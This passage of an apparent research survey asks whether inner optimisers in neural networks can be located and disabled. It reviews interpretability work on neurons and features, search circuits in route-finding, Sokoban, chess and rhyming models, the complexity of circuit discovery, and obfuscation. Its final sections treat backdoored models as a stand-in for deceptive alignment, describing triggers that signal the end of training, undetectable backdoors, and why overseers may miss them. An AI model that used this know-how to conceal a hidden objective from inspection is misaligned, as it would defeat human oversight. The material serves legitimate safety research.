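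This is a problem for any claim that a sub-circuit is an inner optimiser. One sub-circuit might appear to compare options while another, equally faithful, appears to apply fixed rules. To decide between them, researchers need evidence about how the full network computes its answer, such as what happens when they change the value it appears to assign to one option.

### Spread-out features and the choice of basis

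The size of a sub-circuit also depends on the basis, which is the set of units that researchers use to describe the network's activity. Suppose a network represents "the exit is to the left" by raising the activity of 100 neurons by 0.1 each. Describing this takes 100 units if the units are neurons, but only one if the units are directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A computation that uses ten such directions could therefore be described as a sub-circuit of ten directions or of a thousand neurons.

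The choice also affects what ablation removes. Setting the 100 neurons to zero removes everything they represent, while subtracting the one direction removes the information about the exit and leaves the rest of their activity in place.

For several years, most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units for analysing a network. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

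Percentages of neurons and percentages of features are hard to compare because there can be many more features than neurons. *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses 589,824 features to describe GPT-2 Small, 16 times its number of neurons. A sub-circuit of 200 units would be 0.5% of the neurons but 0.03% of the features. The features are also only an approximation learned by a second network, so a compact sub-circuit of features may leave out part of what the model does.

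More recent work has strengthened the case for describing sub-circuits in terms of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that sub-circuits can be as sparse in neurons as in the features of sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata explains that both contain a V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

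Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how much weak activity researchers count and on what they regard as one job. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

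Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, partly because the models are different. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

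In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs at once. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the others, though some have several unrelated roles.

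The remaining 7.8% is not a fixed sub-circuit, because different neurons can be among the strongest for each token. A model could use a small share of its neurons on every token and still use all of them over a long text. The share also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured it in 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in each. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

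In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution each time.

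They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A sub-circuit can therefore be large even if its neurons have clear meanings. A search inside a model might likewise use thousands of neurons that each have one understandable job.

Understanding each neuron would not necessarily reveal the search either, because whether a process is a search depends on how its neurons work together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

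## Where search has been found in trained networks

Researchers have found computation that resembles search in networks that solve graph problems, play games and write verse. Such a network contains an inner optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, only if it compares options using an objective that it represents. Most of the experiments show only part of this.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

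No examples of inner optimisers were known when Hubinger and colleagues wrote about them in 2019. In 2023, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues made an early claim to have found one, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They studied transformers that predict the next item in a sequence of numbers. A different hidden rule generates each sequence, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the items so far.

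Their hypothesis was that the transformer does this by running its own gradient descent. Its activations hold a simple model of the sequence, Φ, which predicts each item from the one before. The layers then adjust Φ to reduce the squared error on the sequence so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)².

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, with Φ starting at 0. The error is ½(2² + 4²) = 10, and its slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of 0.1 times the slope raises Φ to 1. Further steps bring Φ close to 2, so the predicted next item is close to 8.

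Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can take such a step if each position in the sequence also holds the previous item. In the transformers they trained, the first layer gathers neighbouring items into one position, as the theory predicts.

This process has a represented objective, but that objective is nearly the same prediction error that training reduces, and the mechanism spans several layers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, object that fitting a linear model does not amount to agentic behaviour. The transformer does not plan or choose actions. The transformer results are good evidence that networks can learn optimisation algorithms, at least on artificial sequences, but not that they contain agents with goals of their own.

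### Shortest routes

The smallest circuit so far comes from a network that measures routes. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained a graph neural network, which passes values along the links of a graph, to find the distance from a starting point to other points. A standard method for this is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates the distance d of each point v from its neighbours u:

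d(v) ← min over u of [d(u) + w(u, v)],

where w is the length of the link. If one neighbour is at distance 3 along a link of length 4, and another is at distance 5 along a link of length 1, the new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6.

The network has two layers, one for each of two updates. It was trained on graphs of at most six points but also worked on graphs of up to 200. During training, a penalty on large weights pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. To find the circuit, the researchers estimated how strongly each of the network's 18,240 connections between neurons affected the output. They then built complete paths from input to output around the connections with the largest estimated effects.

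The resulting circuit has ten connections, about 0.05% of the total. The whole network has a relative error of 0.0578, and the circuit alone has a slightly lower error of 0.0545. Removing the circuit from the network raises the error to about 21,871.

These were close to ideal conditions for finding a small circuit. Nerem and colleagues had already proved that this kind of training leads to Bellman-Ford, and they had predicted the ten-parameter circuit. The designers also built the minimum operation into the network, so the ten parameters compute the sums for the possible routes and a fixed, untrained operation compares them. The objective, the shortest distance, is exactly what the network was trained to compute.

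The circuit also shrank gradually. The whole network worked on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when the circuit was still much larger. The final circuit of ten connections worked by itself only after about 3,000 passes. In another set-up, the smallest circuit appeared only after about 18,000. A network can therefore perform well long before its circuit becomes compact, and without the penalty the circuit might never become compact.

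### Reachable points

Search can also emerge without a built-in comparison. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (September 2026), Cheng and Zhang trained small transformers on problems made of statements such as "A is B", each of which is a one-way link in a graph. The question names a starting point and two candidates, and the transformer must pick the candidate that can be reached from the starting point. The right candidate was three to six links away in training and seven to twelve in the harder tests.

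Cheng and Zhang compared five versions of the same four-layer transformer. The version that did best on long problems feeds its output vector back in as its next input instead of writing out its reasoning. It produces six such vectors and then has to answer from them alone.

Most of the versions did well on problems like those in training, but three relied on shortcuts. Two favoured candidates with few incoming links, which were more often correct in training. The third, which had learned to write out correct proofs, chose its first step by a similar shortcut and did worst on long problems. As with the two maze models, good performance on familiar problems did not show which method a transformer was using.

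To test for search in the best version, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differed only in where two links led, which reversed the correct answer. They then copied one of the six vectors from one run into the other. When the changed links were near the starting point, copying an early vector could reverse the model's answer. When they were further along the chain, only copying a later vector could. This is the expected pattern if the transformer works outwards from the starting point.

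They next looked for the components that do this work. The transformer has 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, 20 components in total. They replaced components with their average outputs one at a time, always choosing the replacement that did the least damage. They stopped with eight components left, when any further replacement would have reduced agreement with the whole network below 90% or changed its scores too much.

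On long problems that Cheng and Zhang had not used for pruning, the eight components gave the same answer as the whole network 90.9% of the time. Agreement fell to 52.7% when they replaced these eight instead of the rest, and to 55.8% when they kept eight random components. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%. The sub-circuit also reproduced most of the effect of copying vectors between runs. Copying raised the share of reversed answers by up to 63.9 percentage points in the sub-circuit and 69.9 in the whole network.

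The main components, all in the last layer, have the following roles.

- *Head 1* follows links. It matches the points reached so far with the left-hand sides of statements and copies the right-hand sides. If the current vector represents the point r, and the statements include "r is a" and "r is b", the head retrieves a and b.
- *The MLP layer* helps to put the retrieved points into the next vector, so that the next step can start from them. It works together with the running total that passes from layer to layer, which carries some of the information even when the MLP layer's output is frozen.
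- *Heads 1, 2 and 4* compare the points reached with the two candidates. Head 1 has the strongest effect on this matching during the repeated steps, and head 2 matters most when the transformer produces its answer.

One step can cover more than one link, and the transformer performed equally well with five, six or seven vectors, so it does not simply follow one link per step.

This is search in a reasonably full sense, because the transformer explores several branches and selects a candidate based on whether the search reaches it. That criterion comes from the question, and there is no sign that the transformer has an aim beyond answering correctly. The figure of eight components covers only the repeated steps, and all 20 still operate when the transformer reads the problem and writes the answer. Some of the search may happen during reading, since the positions of the candidates already contain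 information about the graph around them.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study an even simpler search in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent explores a hidden tree and receives a reward only when it finds the goal. They prove that training can produce depth-first search, in which the agent follows a branch to its end and turns back if the goal isn't there. One attention head records which branches the agent has tried, and another detects dead ends. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the agent can search deeper ones, and it did so in simulations with up to four levels.

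This simplified transformer has only these two attention heads, so the result does not show that search would be a small part of a larger network. The agent also searches by moving through the tree one step at a time, which is closer to Demski's control than to selection. In a variant where some branches are more likely to hold the goal and finding it quickly earns more reward, the agent learns to try the likelier branches first. This gives it a stored ranking of its options, but that ranking serves the training goal.

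### A planner that fills most of a network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a network that learned to play Sokoban through reward alone. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step.

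The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid that holds one number for each square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the network's plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box or the player will later move right from that square. Of these 59, 20 represent the paths of boxes, 10 represent the player's path, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move or the positions of targets, and 21 of them have no clear interpretation.

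To test this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes a stored plan but keeps anything the network can work out immediately. Disrupting the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while disrupting the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more plan channels, they also disrupted a random 37 of them. This reduced the share by 41.3%, about four times as much as disrupting the 37 non-plan channels.

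The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages.

1. *Starting paths.* Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player. They mark the first squares of possible paths, forwards from each box and backwards from each target.
2. *Extending them.* Other weights lengthen the paths. If the "right" channel is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right. Similar but weaker weights turn corners, so the network prefers to continue straight.
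3. *Backtracking.* Walls produce negative values, which stop a path. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative values back along them, which cancels the last few squares and allows an alternative to grow.
4. *Choosing.* When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In one level, the network built a path backwards from a target until the path hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to an earlier junction, and the network extended a different branch from there and found a correct route. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the backtracking failed and the network planned a route through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

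This detailed account of the mechanism is stronger evidence than the disruption figures alone. The same mechanisms also appeared in four networks trained separately. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this is an agentic mesa-optimiser, and it is the clearest case so far. The network compares competing paths, and the values in its channels partly measure how good each path is. Targets raise these values and obstacles lower them. The network makes the comparison separately at each square, but the values that decide it spread along the whole path.

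The network's objective also differs slightly from the training goal. Training penalises every step, but the network's values do not depend on path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer path. The difference is harmless, but it shows that a network can learn a substitute for part of its training goal, much as Christiano's upstream daemons do.

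The planner takes up 59 of this network's 96 channels, or 61%. Those channels hold both the plan and its value, so deleting channels to remove the objective would also remove the planning. The experiments do not show that the 59 channels could solve levels without the other 37.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, which can choose a move in a single pass. The network has 109 million parameters and 360 attention heads in 15 layers, and it processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes the tokens of a text.

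"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which the player to move makes the first and third moves. The experiment replaced the network's activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move would end had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The average effect of the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle was less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

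One attention head carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. The head's attention pattern has 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the number for this pair had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the effect was at least equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, also identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

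A single number can therefore be crucial to a decision, but it is only part of the look-ahead circuit. Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops and rooks, and evidence that the network uses these heads to work out the consequences of later moves. They did not measure how few components could reproduce the network's choices.

Their experiments also followed only the best line, so they did not show that the network considers alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Altering the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh. The mechanism varies with the position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent's reply lands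 on the same square as the player's first move, and much less in other puzzles. A sub-circuit that explains the look-ahead in one type of puzzle could therefore fail to explain it in another.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, and did this for every layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move from an intermediate layer was correct but the final move was not. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted towards safer play and away from the sacrifices that many of the solutions required.

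The researchers tested this explanation by reducing the weight that the network put on the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The network has a second output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the puzzles with lost solutions, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So the network represents how good positions are but does not always choose moves accordingly. The training goal does not explain the mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates training targets, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1%.

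There is good evidence that this network looks ahead and some evidence that it considers several lines of play. We still don't know whether it ranks those lines by an objective. Its departure from the training goal seems to come from a learned preference for safe play that acts after the look-ahead, so removing or redirecting the look-ahead would leave that preference in place.

### Rhymes in language models

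Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning in language models, because the words in the middle of a line have to lead to a rhyme at its end. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the next line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the researchers detected planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another put the new word into the line in 70% of 25 poems.

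Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models. In one test, the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" in one run and "fear" in another. They copied the activations at the line break from the second run into the first. If the next line then rhymed with "fear", information at the line break must have affected the choice of rhyme.

Only Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the four Gemma 3 models tested, showed a clear effect. Copying all the activations at the line break in the best layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time. The other 13 models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could still read the coming rhyme at the line break, although copying the activations there had almost no effect. A network can therefore contain information it doesn't use, which is a reason for caution about any search that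 only a probe has detected.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in two layers, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing the rhyme through these heads alone worked 57% of the time, about 90% as often as copying everything. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did heads that attend to the comma before the line break.

The evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. The experiment also shows what happens when researchers insert different information, which is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the heads. More importantly, the heads pass on the sound the line has to end with. Nothing in the experiment shows the model generating several words and comparing them, so these heads are not a search circuit.

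Jacopin tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and adding one for "around" raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. This worked only at the last position before the word. Jacopin first described the result as a replication of the finding about Claude, but corrected this in July 2026 after further tests showed that the same change had no effect at the line break. Changing a word immediately before the model writes it is much weaker evidence of planning than changing it a line ahead.

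The results also depend on the method. Jacopin tried six simpler ways of changing the rhyme without success, but cites work by Maar and colleagues in which one of them worked. Hanna and Ameisen report rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, whereas Ma and Rui found no causal effect at the line break in that family.

None of this work identifies an objective that a language model uses to rank its plans, let alone one that differs from its training goal. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems.

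### What the fractions measure

The part where search was found makes up 0.05% of the connections in the shortest-route network, 40% of the components in Cheng and Zhang's repeated steps, and 61% of the channels in the Sokoban network. Connections, components and channels differ too much in size for these percentages to be used to rank the three networks by how compact their search is.

Counting weights instead of components would change the figure for Cheng and Zhang's transformer, because an MLP layer has about 393,000 weights and an attention head has about 66,000. The eight components Cheng and Zhang kept include at least one of the four MLP layers. These eight hold about a third of the weights in the 20 components if they include only one MLP layer, and about 70% if they include all four.

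The total also depends on how large a network the developers chose to train. Adding unused neurons to the shortest-route network would reduce the circuit's share without changing the circuit. A network that learns only to plan is likely to use most of its capacity for planning, so the Sokoban figure is a poor guide to a language model, which also has to store facts and grammar.

Most of these networks have no abilities besides search, so disabling the search can't damage any others. But He and colleagues also trained networks on several tasks at once. One network learned to calculate distances and to identify which points can be reached. Its circuit has only 11 of 18,432 connections, because the network uses the distance for both tasks and classifies points with a small distance as reachable. Removing the circuit makes the distances wrong and causes the network to classify every point as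 reachable.

Another network learned seven graph tasks, with mixed success. For each task, a circuit with less than 1% of the network's 99,712 connections captured much of what the network does. But circuits overlapped substantially within two groups of tasks: three that depend on the lengths of links, and three based on exploring a graph depth-first. Removing the circuit for one of these tasks would therefore probably damage the others in its group.

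## Whether the circuit can be found and recognised

Researchers have found search mostly in small networks, and they knew which task each network was solving and roughly which algorithm to look for. An overseer of a large general-purpose model would have neither advantage. They would have to find a small circuit among an enormous number of candidates, recognise it as an optimiser, and work out whether its objective is bad, which a map of its components may not show.

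### The cost of finding a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* how hard various circuit searches are in the worst case. They treat each neuron as a separate unit and study multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neurons. Transformers contain such stacks, so the results are also relevant to searches for neurons in language models. They use the following classes of problem.

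- *Polynomial time*: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally regard these problems as feasible.
- *NP*: a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is NP-hard and also in NP.
- *Σ₂ᵖ*: the question is whether some answer passes every one of a possibly exponential number of tests. The hardest of these problems, the Σ₂ᵖ-complete ones, are probably harder than anything in NP.
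- *#P*: the task is to count the answers to a problem in NP.
- *W[1]-hard*: the problem probably stays hard even when some chosen quantity, such as the size of the answer, is small.

Suppose an overseer wants to find a set of at most u neurons that reproduces a network's output on one known input when the other neurons are removed. Checking a proposed set takes one run, but finding a set is NP-complete. If the set has to reproduce the output on every possible input, even checking a proposed set is hard, and finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A network that takes images of 784 black or white pixels, for example, has about 10^236 possible inputs.

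| What the overseer looks for | On known inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that carry one run's output into another when researchers copy their values | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that include a member of every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
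| A faithful circuit of any size, with one component known to be essential | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

The small size of an inner optimiser doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. There are about 3 × 10^33 ways to choose 10 neurons from 10,000, which is far too many to try. A laptop could run an algorithm that needed only about 2^10 × 10,000 steps, or about 10 million. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a faithful circuit is W[1]-hard even when both the circuit and the depth of the network are small, which makes an algorithm of that kind very unlikely to exist for all networks.

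Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not help in the worst case either. Unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage the overseer chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of randomised method, such as those that give the right answer with high probability. Counting the circuits that are faithful on a known input is #P-complete, so an overseer can't easily find out whether they are common enough for a rough search to find one.

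A developer who wants to disable an inner optimiser would want to find a set of neurons that includes at least one from every faithful circuit for its behaviour, because any circuit left intact may still produce that behaviour. Finding a small set of this kind is NP-hard even for one known input, and Adolfi and colleagues think that feasible versions of the problem are unlikely without substantial restrictions.

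The feasible searches give weaker results. Researchers can look for neurons that respond to a concept by running the network on examples with and without it and comparing each neuron's activity. This could reveal a neuron that responds to signs that the network is unobserved, but only if the overseer has thought of that situation and has examples of it.

Another feasible check is to take a group of neurons that the overseer already suspects and test whether removing any combination of them changes the output. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations and 40 have about a trillion, however large the rest of the network is. A small circuit is therefore easier to examine once the overseer has located it, though its size may not make it easier to locate.

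The search for a faithful circuit with one essential component, which Hadad and colleagues call quasi-minimal, is fast. Suppose researchers put a network's 1,024 components in any order and remove the first 512. If the rest still reproduce the output, a breaking point lies among them. If not, it lies among those removed. Each test halves the range, so ten tests identify a component whose removal breaks a working circuit. But that circuit may not be small, because the breaking point may come after only three removals, which would leave 1,021 components.

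Hadad and colleagues compare the number of checks that different methods need for a network with n components. Repeatedly halving the search range takes about log n checks. A single pass that tries to remove each component in turn takes n checks and usually gives a smaller circuit. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed takes up to about n² checks. For 10,000 components, the three methods need about 14, 10,000 and up to 100 million checks.

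In their digit network, certifying one circuit by a single pass over 31 neurons took about ten minutes, or about 20 seconds per check. At that speed, a network of 10,000 components would take about five minutes by halving, just over two days by a single pass and up to 63 years by repeated passes. Each check would also take longer in a larger network.

None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues try to find it by looking for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network, but a network with 10,000 components has about 167 billion possible groups of up to three.

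### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof that a search is NP-hard shows that an efficient method for it would also solve other famously hard problems. Researchers prove this by translating such problems into networks whose weights encode them. The proof shows that some networks are hard to search, but not that gradient descent often produces them.

People also solve many NP-complete problems in practice. The best known is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. Programs for it work well on many large formulas, although their worst-case running times are very long. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the circuit searches that are NP-complete on known inputs into satisfiability problems and use these programs. Researchers can't do the same when the circuit must be faithful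 on every input, because that problem is probably outside NP.

Researchers found the ten-connection circuit in the shortest-route network without an exhaustive search, which shows that a circuit in a trained network can be easy to find. But the training had favoured a compact circuit, and most developers of large models don't train for one.

Some evidence also suggests that circuits in different parts of a model have features in common. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learns to remove connections from a model while preserving a chosen behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found faithful circuits for others without a new search for each one. Training on some behaviours would not help with others if they were all unrelated. However, these circuits are faithful on sampled inputs and may not be the smallest.

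Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes general searches easy, but they think the evidence so far counts against it. Existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts, and their results vary between tasks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit a method finds can change markedly when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

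This instability doesn't necessarily mean that circuits are hard to find. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect sub-circuits in one tiny network, and when there are many, a method might return a different one each time. An overseer could then easily find a faithful circuit but struggle to identify the one the network uses. So the worst-case results are a good reason to doubt any claim that a fast method always finds the smallest circuit, but only weak evidence that nobody can find a useful one.

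### Obfuscation

A network might also be hard to read because something has concealed its workings. The strongest concealment that cryptographers think possible in general is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits of the same size have identical outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one was rewritten. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator under well-studied assumptions that certain problems are hard.

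For instance, obfuscation could hide the 1,025-gate circuit's decision to cooperate. This wouldn't matter for safety if the circuit cooperated on every input, because it would behave exactly like a circuit without that decision. The danger comes from circuits that behave differently on a few inputs.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. The game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and has four steps.

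1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to work out which.

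The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows. The class is defendable to the extent that some method lets the defender win against every attacker strategy.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could pick two that differ only slightly and call either one the original, and the defender would have no evidence of which one it was.

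The defender also has an easier job than someone who must judge a model without a suspicious input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable to an efficient inspector who sees the whole model but no trigger.

### When the defender can win

For a defender with unlimited time, the answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. In a class with dimension d, there are d inputs for which the labels of all but one give no information about the last.

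Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, down to a minimum of one half, the chance of winning by guessing.

1. The defender runs the function on slightly more than 1/(5ε) random inputs, leaving out the suspicious one.
2. A learning algorithm uses the results to predict the answer for the suspicious input.
3. The defender repeats this many times with new inputs and takes a majority vote.
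4. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects it.

An altered function agrees with the original almost everywhere, so each batch has at most about a one in five chance of including an input where they differ. Batches without such an input contain only the original's outputs, and from these the algorithm usually predicts what the original would output. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If ε were one in a thousand, each batch would have only about 200 inputs, too few to learn from in such a flexible class.

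The general proof uses an exponential-time learning algorithm, but some classes have faster learning algorithms. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that nearly always matches that function. The defender can use that algorithm in the same voting method, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

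If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. No polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when the original and altered functions differ on a single input. One-way functions make it possible for a circuit's outputs to look random to every efficient learner, which keeps an efficient defender from predicting the original's answer from examples. Obfuscation keeps the defender from efficiently finding the alteration by reading the circuit.

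The defender still has enough information to win. The class's VC dimension grows only polynomially, so with unlimited time the defender would almost always win when ε is tiny. As with Christiano's minimal circuit, an answer can exist even when nobody has a feasible way to find it.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, taking the branch that matches the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 1,024 reaches a given leaf at depth ten. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf in the original or the altered tree. In a tree of moderate size, an ordinary input seldom reaches a deep leaf.

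Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and may differ on at most one input in 2^40. The leaves that the trigger reaches in the two trees must then have a combined depth of at least 40, so at least one is 20 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree at most about 0.1% of the time, so the defender can reject any input that takes 20 or more questions and will seldom be wrong. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many examples.

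Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this *mechanistic*, because it uses the way the function computed its answer, but they have few other examples. For Boolean formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method. The formula gives the wrong answer on only one input, yet every gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event.

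No one yet knows whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This matters for transformers because the constant-depth circuits that describe a single pass have equivalents of this kind.

### What the game leaves out

The game is partly a model of deceptive alignment. The original function stands for a fully cooperative model, the altered one for a deceptive model, and the trigger for an input that shows the deceptive model it is no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues identify the attacker as the weak point of the comparison. In the game, the trigger is random and the attacker has to work around it, whereas the conditions for misbehaviour in a trained model come from the architecture and the training data and need not be random.

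This is a particular problem for defences that rely on learning, because models trained on a deceptive model's answers might acquire the same deception and vote to accept it. A mechanistic defence seems more likely to carry over, since it could detect the process a model uses to conclude that training has ended.

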